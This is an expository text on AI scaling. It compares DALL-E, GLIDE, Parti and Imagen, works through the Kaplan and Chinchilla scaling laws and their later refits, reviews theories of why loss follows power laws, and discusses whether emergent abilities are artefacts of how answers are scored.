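The human ratings support the same conclusion. Raters preferred DALL-E 2 to GLIDE 48.9% of the time for realism and 45.3% for matching the caption. With a margin of error of about three points, the two systems were level on realism and GLIDE was slightly better at following captions. DALL-E 2 was clearly ahead only in diversity, where raters preferred it 70.5% of the time. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to guidance, which makes GLIDE's pictures converge on the same colours and camera angles as it gets stronger. In DALL-E 2, the image embedding fixes the content before guidance acts on the decoder.

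Most of the measured gain from DALL-E to DALL-E 2 therefore came with a new method, not with more training compute. This makes the pair poor evidence for the benefits of scaling, which people usually cite it to support. Scale may still have mattered, because all three systems were large for their time and GLIDE's small version did worse.

"Method" also covers several changes, including diffusion, guidance, the removal of lossy codes, and a smaller model trained for longer. The blur test and the Elo scores separate the effects of some of these, but OpenAI did not report results for a version of DALL-E with guidance, which would have been the most useful additional comparison.

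The comparison also leaves out some of what impressed the public in 2022. DALL-E 2's largest images have sixteen times as many pixels as DALL-E's, but the FID scores are for the smaller size and do not measure the benefit of higher resolution. The extra model that produces the larger images has only 300 million parameters, so higher resolution did not require a much larger system. OpenAI also trained the public version for longer than the one in the paper, on a larger dataset filtered for attractive and safe images. The published scores are for the version in the paper, so they cannot show how much of the public's impression came from the extra data and training.

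### Experiments that changed the scale

GLIDE's success does not show whether OpenAI could have improved DALL-E as much by enlarging it, but Google researchers soon found evidence that more scale would have helped. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Parti, a system that, like DALL-E, predicts 1,024 image codes one after another. The researchers trained versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and reported that image quality and the match to the text improved consistently with size. The largest version reached an FID of 7.23, better than DALL-E 2's.

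The four Parti models used the same collections of images, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of size. Comparing Parti with DALL-E does not isolate size, because Parti also had a sharper image compressor, a separate encoder for the caption, and guidance. It trained for 450,000 updates on about 3.7 billion examples, more than eight times as many as DALL-E, and by the usual rule its largest model used roughly ten times DALL-E's training compute. Parti shows that DALL-E's general approach had not reached its limit, but to get further with it, OpenAI would have needed to fix some of DALL-E's weaknesses as well as use more compute.

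Another Google system, Imagen, reached almost the same score using diffusion. Saharia and colleagues reported an FID of 7.27 with a main image model of 2 billion parameters, a text encoder of 4.6 billion, and two smaller models for enlarging the image. At least on this measure, a large model of DALL-E's kind could match a diffusion model, so the advantage that diffusion showed in GLIDE was not fixed.

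Imagen also provides evidence about where to add parameters. Its text encoder came from T5, a language model that Google had trained on text alone, and the researchers kept it unchanged while they trained the image models. When they tried different sizes of text encoder and image model, enlarging either improved the pictures, but enlarging the text encoder helped much more. This supports scaling the text encoder in particular. Much of the benefit came from compute that Google had already used to train T5, which is not counted in the compute used to train Imagen's image models.

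Yu and colleagues found less benefit from pretraining a text encoder, which only marginally improved the loss of their 3-billion-parameter model. Their encoder kept changing while the model learned to make images, and afterwards it did worse on language tests. Imagen's encoder stayed fixed during this stage, so its language ability could not decline. This may explain why Imagen benefited more, although Yu and colleagues left the question for later research.

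Imagen's results also show a weakness in FID. On MS-COCO, versions of Imagen with T5 and CLIP encoders scored about the same. Saharia and colleagues wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories, such as unusual colours, numbers of objects and text within the picture. Raters preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories. Comparisons that rely on MS-COCO can therefore miss improvements in how well a system follows complicated instructions.

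Later studies tested scale in diffusion transformers, which use a transformer to remove the noise. GLIDE and Imagen use a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and expands it again. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that making a transformer wider or deeper improved both image quality and the match between image and text. A model with twice as many layers learned about 1.5 times as fast. Each step also took twice the arithmetic, so if the speed refers to training steps, the deeper model needed about a third more compute to reach the same point. The transformers in that study also needed more compute than U-Nets for similar results.

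Design made a large difference among the transformers too. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares several designs with the U-Nets from Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators. A LargeDiT transformer needed 4.4 billion parameters to come close to a version of the U-Net from SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. Another design, U-ViT, matched SDXL's U-Net with 2.3 billion. U-ViT still required about three times as much arithmetic per step as that U-Net, so judging it by its number of parameters would underestimate the computation it needs.

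The benefit of a design change can also depend on how researchers measure scale. *i1* (2026), an openly published recipe for training image generators, tests design choices on models of five sizes. One choice was whether to include a mechanism that gives the network the image's noise level. With one type of text component, models with and without it performed about equally for their number of parameters, but those with it did better for the same training compute. Several other changes that looked promising in early tests did not help consistently across the five sizes. A result from a single pair of models, such as DALL-E and GLIDE, might also differ at another scale.

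In the survey *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) attributes the field's progress to a combination of better algorithms, more data and more compute. The experiments fit this explanation better than one based on scale alone.

### Colours and spelling

DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at assigning properties to the right objects. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, DALL-E 2 often mixed up the colours. Alexander's bet was about this kind of mistake, which DALL-E had also made. When asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, DALL-E sometimes put sweaters on both animals.

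Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's image embedding caused DALL-E 2 to mix up the attributes of objects. The embedding may record that a picture contains red, blue and two cubes without recording which cube is which colour. In ordinary training data that is usually enough to match a picture with its caption, so training does little to make CLIP learn more. They tested the idea by encoding existing pictures with CLIP and having the decoder rebuild them. The rebuilt pictures also mixed up colours and sizes. Since no caption had to be interpreted, this is good evidence that the embedding loses the information. The decoder could also use the caption directly, as GLIDE does, but that helped little.

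DALL-E 2 was also poor at spelling. For the prompt "A sign that says deep learning", it drew signs with garbled letters. The embedding may not contain exact spellings. Like GPT-3, the system receives text as tokens, so it can only learn how to write a word from training images that show it. The researchers traced the lack of detail in busy scenes to the decoder, which works at only 64 by 64 pixels. They expected a higher starting resolution to help, though it would require more compute.

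These failures show that a model can make better pictures overall without giving better control over what is in them. DALL-E 2's decoder is as large as GLIDE's main model, so a lack of parameters does not explain why DALL-E 2 was worse with colours. Its image embedding made its pictures more varied but also discarded information that GLIDE could use.

Greater size did help when the design stayed the same. GLIDE's smaller versions often failed to attach properties to the right objects, and they were worse than the 3.5-billion-parameter model at arranging coloured blocks. Even the large model failed on more unusual requests, including a mouse hunting a lion and a car with triangular wheels.

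Imagen addressed the problem through its text encoder. It uses T5's representation of every token in the caption, so it doesn't have to fit the whole scene into one CLIP image embedding. Raters also preferred T5 to CLIP in the DrawBench categories for colours and for text in pictures, which suggests that better language processing reduced both kinds of error. Parti's published examples include legible signs with phrases of several words, and Yu and colleagues report that its largest model handled complex scenes best. They selected those examples, however, so the pictures don't show how often Parti succeeded.

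Changes on the language side were still producing gains in 2026. In the *i1* experiments, a larger adapter, the component that prepares the text encoder's output for the image model, consistently gave better performance for a given number of parameters. This is consistent with the Imagen finding that an image generator benefits from devoting more of its capacity to the caption. Each kind of error, such as swapping two colours or misspelling a word, needs its own test, because an improvement in general performance does not show how often a model still makes that error.

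## Controlled experiments on model size, data and compute

A scaling experiment extends the approach of the GPT-3 and Parti series to dozens or hundreds of small models of one design, trained on one kind of data. The researchers vary the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, and keep the other factors plentiful enough not to limit the models. They then plot each model's loss (y) against the factor they varied (x), on a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. If the points fall on a straight line, the relationship is a power law, y = a × xᵇ, and the slope of the line is the exponent b. The researchers can extend the line to predict the loss of a model that is too expensive to train as an experiment.

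### Power laws for language models

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported the experiments that made this approach famous. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters that turn tokens into numbers. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from an expanded version of GPT-2's web text. When only one factor limited a model, its loss L followed one of three formulas:

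L ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for N parameters,

L ≈ (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for D tokens of data,

L ≈ (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for C petaflop/s-days of compute, divided in the best way between parameters and data.

The exponents are small, so improvement is steady but expensive. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by

100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79.

With a scaling exponent of 0.05 for compute, a hundredfold increase in compute would lower a loss of 3 to about 2.4, and a further hundredfold increase would lower it to about 1.9. Ord's claim that halving the loss takes a million times as much compute agrees with this exponent, since 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5%.

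The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The trend also held for other kinds of text, including books and Wikipedia, where the loss was higher by a nearly constant amount but fell at almost the same rate.

Kaplan and colleagues then estimated how best to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best plan seemed to be to train a very large model on relatively little text and stop well before it had finished improving. They estimated that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. On this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more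 important than big data". OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3, using only 1.7 training tokens per parameter.

The three formulas could not all hold forever, because if text grows that slowly, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though most of these figures could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction. They speculated that transformers might reach their best possible performance at that point. GPT-3 had already used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, just over a third of that compute.

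### Images, video and mathematics

Later the same year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, ran similar experiments on images, video, mathematics problems, and images paired with captions. They used transformers of the same kind as GPT-3 and DALL-E. The losses again followed power laws, but most of the curves needed an extra constant:

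L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α,

where x is the number of parameters or the compute. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, the floor that no amount of scale can remove. The rest of the loss is reducible and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

The table shows the fitted floors and exponents for compute, with the share of the reducible loss that would remain after a hundredfold increase.

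| Data | Floor | Exponent | Reducible loss left after 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 42% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 63% |
| Images as a grid of 1,024 codes | 3.17 | 0.12 | 58% |
| Images generated from captions | 1.93 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 52% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 46% |
| Language | not estimated | 0.048 | 80% of the whole loss |

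DALL-E also predicts 1,024 image codes, so these results are better evidence than DALL-E 2 that generators like DALL-E improve with scale. They also show that the gains a power law predicts can be limited. At 8 by 8 pixels, models with a billion parameters had almost nothing left to learn, while larger images would need far larger models to reach the same point.

Henighan and colleagues could not find the floor for language, even with GPT-3's results, so the language curve looked like a pure power law. Language may still have a floor, with no visible bend in the curve because the models were too far above it or had too little data.

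### Chinchilla and the correct balance

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and amount of text.

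The first method trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget, loss plotted against model size formed a valley, with the best size at its lowest point. Smaller models had too few parameters, and larger ones had seen too little text. The third method fitted one formula to all the final losses. Across the three methods, the best number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, so parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 gives a model 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 gives one 32 times larger.

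The researchers tested the result on the compute budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would use the same compute better. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3.

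Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different vocabulary, so some of its lead over Gopher may have come from those changes. In a smaller but fairer test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.7 billion parameters, as Kaplan's law recommended, and the other had 2.8 billion, as their own law recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

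A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for its training budget, but it is not always the best model to build. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the compute-optimal size needs only about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss. A developer who expects many users can therefore train a smaller model on more text and save money each time it produces an answer.

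### The loss of GPT-3 and Chinchilla, worked out

The formula from the third method separates the loss into three parts:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28,

where E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a limited amount of text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

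406.4 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 ≈ 0.061,

410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 ≈ 0.251,

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00.

For Chinchilla it gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

These numbers are predictions for models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's tokens, not measurements of GPT-3's loss on OpenAI's test data.

The formula suggests that GPT-3 was limited more by data than by parameters, since its data term is four times its parameter term. Doubling its parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.013, while doubling its training text would have lowered it by about 0.044. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should train on roughly 4 trillion tokens, about thirteen times as many as GPT-3 did.

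The same data penalty applied to all eight models in the GPT-3 paper's series, so the series measured the gain from making models larger while the shortage of training text grew worse.

The floor also changes the long-range forecast. A successor to Chinchilla with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take a hundred times the compute. The formula predicts that the loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.81, or about 6%, where Kaplan's compute law would predict 21%. No amount of compute could halve GPT-3's loss, because half of 2.00 is below the floor. Ord's million-fold figure therefore depends on treating the loss as if it could fall to zero. Halving only the reducible part takes about 90 times the compute, so progress looks much faster by that measure, although the total loss still falls only slightly.

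### How much depends on the fit

The exact numbers are less secure than the advice to use more text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula. DeepMind had not released the data, so they recovered 245 results from a chart in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five runs with very little text for their size and fitted the same type of formula to the other 240:

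L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The new fit matched the recovered data much better than the published fit. Two mistakes explained most of the difference. DeepMind had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best fit had also stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The early stop made the results look far too certain. DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify a range as narrow as 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent.

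| Formula | Floor | GPT-3, parameter term | GPT-3, data term | GPT-3, loss | Chinchilla, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.690 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 | 1.937 |
| The same before rounding | 1.693 | 0.062 | 0.221 | 1.976 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 | 1.974 |

All three versions put GPT-3 within about 0.03 of the same loss, and in all three its data term is larger than its parameter term. They differ in how large the data term is and how much improvement remains. The refit cuts GPT-3's data term almost in half and adds the difference to the floor. It also cuts the predicted gap between GPT-3 and Chinchilla from about 0.065 to 0.035. Under the refit, the tenfold enlargement of Chinchilla would lower the loss by 4% instead of 6%.

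Some conclusions about particular models depend on which fit is used. With the compute it spent on GPT-3, OpenAI could have trained the 13-billion-parameter model from the same series on about 4 trillion tokens. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.96 for that model, clearly better than GPT-3's. The refit predicts 2.01, the same as GPT-3's, but the smaller model would still have been much cheaper to run.

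The refit made the Chinchilla results more consistent. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which two of the three methods supported, but the published formula from the third implied about 70. The refit also supports 20. The estimate becomes less certain as it is extrapolated further beyond the data. For models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data.

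### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had mishandled the learning rate, which controls how much the optimizer changes the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower the rate gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other explanations with more than 900 training runs. They first copied the main features of the older experiment and got a similar result, then changed one feature at a time.

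| Setup | Exponent for the best number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's approach | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. It lasted so long in the older setup that small models needed extra text just to finish it. This exaggerated how much text small models needed, so the best amount of text seemed to grow too slowly with compute. The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference. The final setup did not use that schedule, and its results still agreed with Chinchilla's.

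Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, gave a simpler account. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters out of their parameter counts, and these make up a large share of a small model but almost none of a large one. Pearce and Song excluded the same parameters from the count in the Chinchilla formula, simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

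The two studies disagree about how much each cause contributed to the gap. Porian and colleagues found that better counting closed less than half of it, partly because they started from Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88 rather than the corrected 0.73. Both studies support an exponent near 0.5. They also show how a small bias among models trained with little compute can change the slope of a line that developers then extend to models trained with millions of times more. GPT-3 was one of the models whose size depended on that line.

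The correction also weakens the case for an early limit. Kaplan and colleagues predicted a crossing because text grew only as C^0.27 in their analysis. If text grows as C^0.5, then under their data law the loss can fall as C^(−0.095 × 0.5), or about C^(−0.048), which is close to the C^(−0.050) of the compute law. The two lines are then almost parallel and cross only at far greater compute.

### How low the loss can go

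The floors that researchers fit to their results are estimates, and each applies only to a particular kind of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) recounts the classic estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that each letter of printed English carries about one bit of information. It also reports that uncertainty per token, measured with language models, is lower in children's stories than in other fiction and higher in poetry. A developer who adds more poetry or computer code to the training text therefore changes the floor.

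Recent models have come close to one estimate of the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models and estimates it at 0.593 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one English letter). The best of those models, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 0.638. If that estimate is right, only about 7% of its loss could still be removed. But the models saw at most 512 bytes of text at a time, and a longer passage would make the next word easier to predict. Kimi-K2-Base's loss is also well below Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. The texts differ, so this does not refute his figure, but it is a reason not to treat a round estimate as a limit.

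### Why the loss follows a power law

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on what would make the curve bend. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) offers a well-known one based on the geometry of data. It assumes that real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph may contain a million pixels, but most combinations are meaningless noise. The dimension d is the number of independent ways in which realistic examples vary.

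Suppose a network covers this space with N small patches and uses a straight-line approximation inside each. Along a line, doubling the number of patches halves their width. In d dimensions the patches must cover every direction, so their width shrinks only as N^(−1/d). The error inside a patch is proportional to the square of its width, and the loss scales with the square of that error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), which is slower when the data vary in more ways.

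Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relationship in artificial tasks where they could control the dimension, and also tested it on image classifiers and small language models. For language, the implied dimension depends on which scaling law is right. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 gives a dimension of about 53, and Chinchilla's 0.34 gives about 12. Unless someone measures the dimension independently, the theory is consistent with either exponent.

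*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) adds a second regime. The patch argument applies when either the parameters or the data are effectively unlimited and the other sets the level of detail. In the second regime, a developer keeps enlarging a model on a fixed dataset. The loss eventually approaches a limit set by the data, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. On this theory, the curve for model size should bend where the model outgrows its data, and more data would move the bend further out. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) applies the theory to a family of chemistry models. The measured exponents were about 1 for model size and about 0.54 for data, from which the paper concludes that data had become the main bottleneck.

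Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed another theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assumed that a network learns many small, separate skills, such as closing a bracket or continuing a numbered list, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also assumed that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1 + α)). A model that has learned the first n skills still fails whenever a rarer one is needed, and summing the frequencies of the skills it lacks gives a loss proportional to n^(−α). If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N, its loss follows a power law in N with the same exponent α.

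On this view, a smooth curve is the average of many sudden steps. The curve continues as long as rarer skills follow the same pattern, and bends if useful skills run out or their frequencies start to fall more steeply. A shortage of text would also bend it, because a model cannot learn a skill that its training data almost never require.

Michaud and colleagues found the predicted behaviour in toy tasks. For real language models, they automatically sorted predictions into skills and tentatively reported that the skills' frequencies matched the observed exponent. Later tests gave mixed support. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Its alternative "domino" model predicts equal exponents for size and steps, which fits published results better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition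 of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that splits a language model's loss by groups of examples and finds breakthroughs hidden in the average. This supports the idea of sudden steps but not the claim about frequencies.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that loss falls with model size because wider models have less interference between features. A model represents far more features of language than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. This interference is inversely proportional to the model's width, almost regardless of how common each feature is. If a model keeps its proportions, its number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the cube of its width, so the loss should fall as about N^(−1/3), very close to Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34. Four families of openly available models also fitted the predictions. If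 this theory is right, the relationship between loss and size should change once a model is wide enough to give each feature its own direction, and a design that stores features with less interference might improve faster.

In the most demanding test so far, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data curve's exponent from two measurements of the text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the curves of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models that they trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Predicting the exponent this way is stronger evidence than fitting a theory to a known exponent, but the formula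 covers only models limited by data, and both datasets are small and narrow compared with the training text of a commercial model.

A more abstract argument also traces the power law to language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a power law for loss from Zipf's law, that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and further stated assumptions. It leaves open why the information in a text should grow with its length in the way the argument requires. These accounts may be compatible, since the statistics of text could set the exponent for data while interference sets the exponent for model size. None gives a reliable figure for the compute at which language models will stop improving.

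### Beyond the tested range

Extrapolation has worked well in some recent tests. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and tested it on five new models trained with up to 113 times as much compute. Every prediction was within 1% of the measured loss, and the average error was 0.26%. Chinchilla's own data are less regular. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to the losses of models with up to 4 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of the larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a formula that allows the line to curve. On a loss of 2, an error of 1.34% is about 0.03, almost as large as the refitted gap between GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

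Forecasts also depend on which small models are used to fit the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of Kaplan's formula and Hoffmann's Chinchilla formula. On one collection of runs with a full grid of model sizes and data amounts, its error far outside the fitted range was 2.32, close to the Chinchilla formula's 2.46. With a sparse set of runs from the same collection, its error was 1.57 and the Chinchilla formula's was 9.82. A developer who can do only a few trial runs may therefore get a poor forecast from a formula that works well on a full set. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully tuned models with only a few million parameters do follow scaling laws, but that researchers should extrapolate from them with care.

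Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also saw the best model size grow more slowly at their highest compute budgets, so their law might still recommend models that are too large. All their runs used less than one full pass over the training text, so their results don't cover training on repeated data.

Scaling experiments also hold the method fixed, so they can't show what a better method would do. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs, an older type of network, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size but did worse on later ones. No one could have predicted the transformer's advantage from a curve for LSTMs alone, or the gain from diffusion and guidance in GLIDE from a curve for DALL-E.

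Finally, the formulas predict only loss, not how a fall in loss changes the number of correct answers. They put Chinchilla's loss only 2% to 3% below GPT-3's, but Chinchilla scored 24 points higher on MMLU. The two models differed in their training text as well as in their scale.

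## What a lower loss is worth in abilities

Toby Ord's "scaling paradox" is that AI has improved impressively even though halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. How puzzling this is depends on how much a small reduction in loss changes what a model can do. In his essay for Forethought, Ord restates the compute requirement by defining accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, while the power is rarely above three in problems that computer scientists consider tractable.

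Ord also observes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, used about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and that each step was a very perceptible leap. With Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by

1 − 70^(−0.05) ≈ 19%.

People therefore noticed a clear improvement even though the loss fell by much less than half. Researchers know fairly well how much scaling a given reduction in loss takes, but the value of that reduction depends on how loss relates to ability.

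Jakub Pachocki responds to the paradox directly in his OpenAI post. He expects that as models approach the lowest possible loss, their loss will appear to improve more slowly, but each small gain will bring a larger leap in intelligence. This is hard to test, because the lowest possible loss is unknown and, as he concedes, loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers makes it much more capable but doesn't improve its prediction of ordinary text.

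Simple arithmetic shows why Pachocki could be right. Suppose that one token in a hundred determines whether an answer is correct, and that a better model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 10% to 90%. Its loss on them falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.022, less than the smallest estimate of the gap between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. The same 0.022 could also come from slightly better predictions of punctuation, which would barely improve the model's abilities. Because the average loss would be the same in both cases, researchers have had to measure abilities separately.

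### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, counts 137 abilities on Wei, Tay and colleagues' full list. Some of the best-known are below, with the smallest model that showed each one.

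| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 series | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Mathematics word problems, with written-out reasoning | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
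| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The most instructive case is WiC, which GPT-3 failed. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google instead enlarged a model of the same general type as GPT-3. This model, PaLM, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters but not at 62 billion, so GPT-3's score in 2020 did not show a permanent limit.

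The table's thresholds are less certain than they look. GPT-3 itself beat chance on WiC when users wrote better prompts, so the barrier was partly the original prompts. The 13-billion-parameter model is in the first row although it got fewer than one in ten three-digit problems right in OpenAI's own test. Wei and colleagues warned that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears. In their example, one team found that fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Another team soon got the benefit from smaller models of a different design.

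### Whether the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

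| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

As the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens in a ten-token answer falls steadily from five to one, while the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 35%. A short test makes the change look more abrupt. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it appears to lack the ability completely.

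Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of symbols that would have to change to correct them. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the right multiple-choice option receives the highest probability.

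This is good evidence that a sudden rise in a score need not reflect a sudden change inside the model. The jump still matters to users, since a sum with four of its five digits right is wrong. The table also supports Pachocki's side of the argument with Ord. Lowering the loss per token from 0.69 to 0.51 adds half a percentage point to the share of perfect answers, while lowering it from 0.11 to 0.01 adds 55 points. Longer answers are even more sensitive to the loss. Under the same assumptions, lowering the loss per token by only 0.001 multiplies the chance of a perfect 1,000-token answer by e, or about 2.7. These numbers are only a guide, because real models can notice and correct a mistake, so their errors aren't independent. The numbers also depend on the loss on the answers, which can fall faster or slower than the loss on general text.

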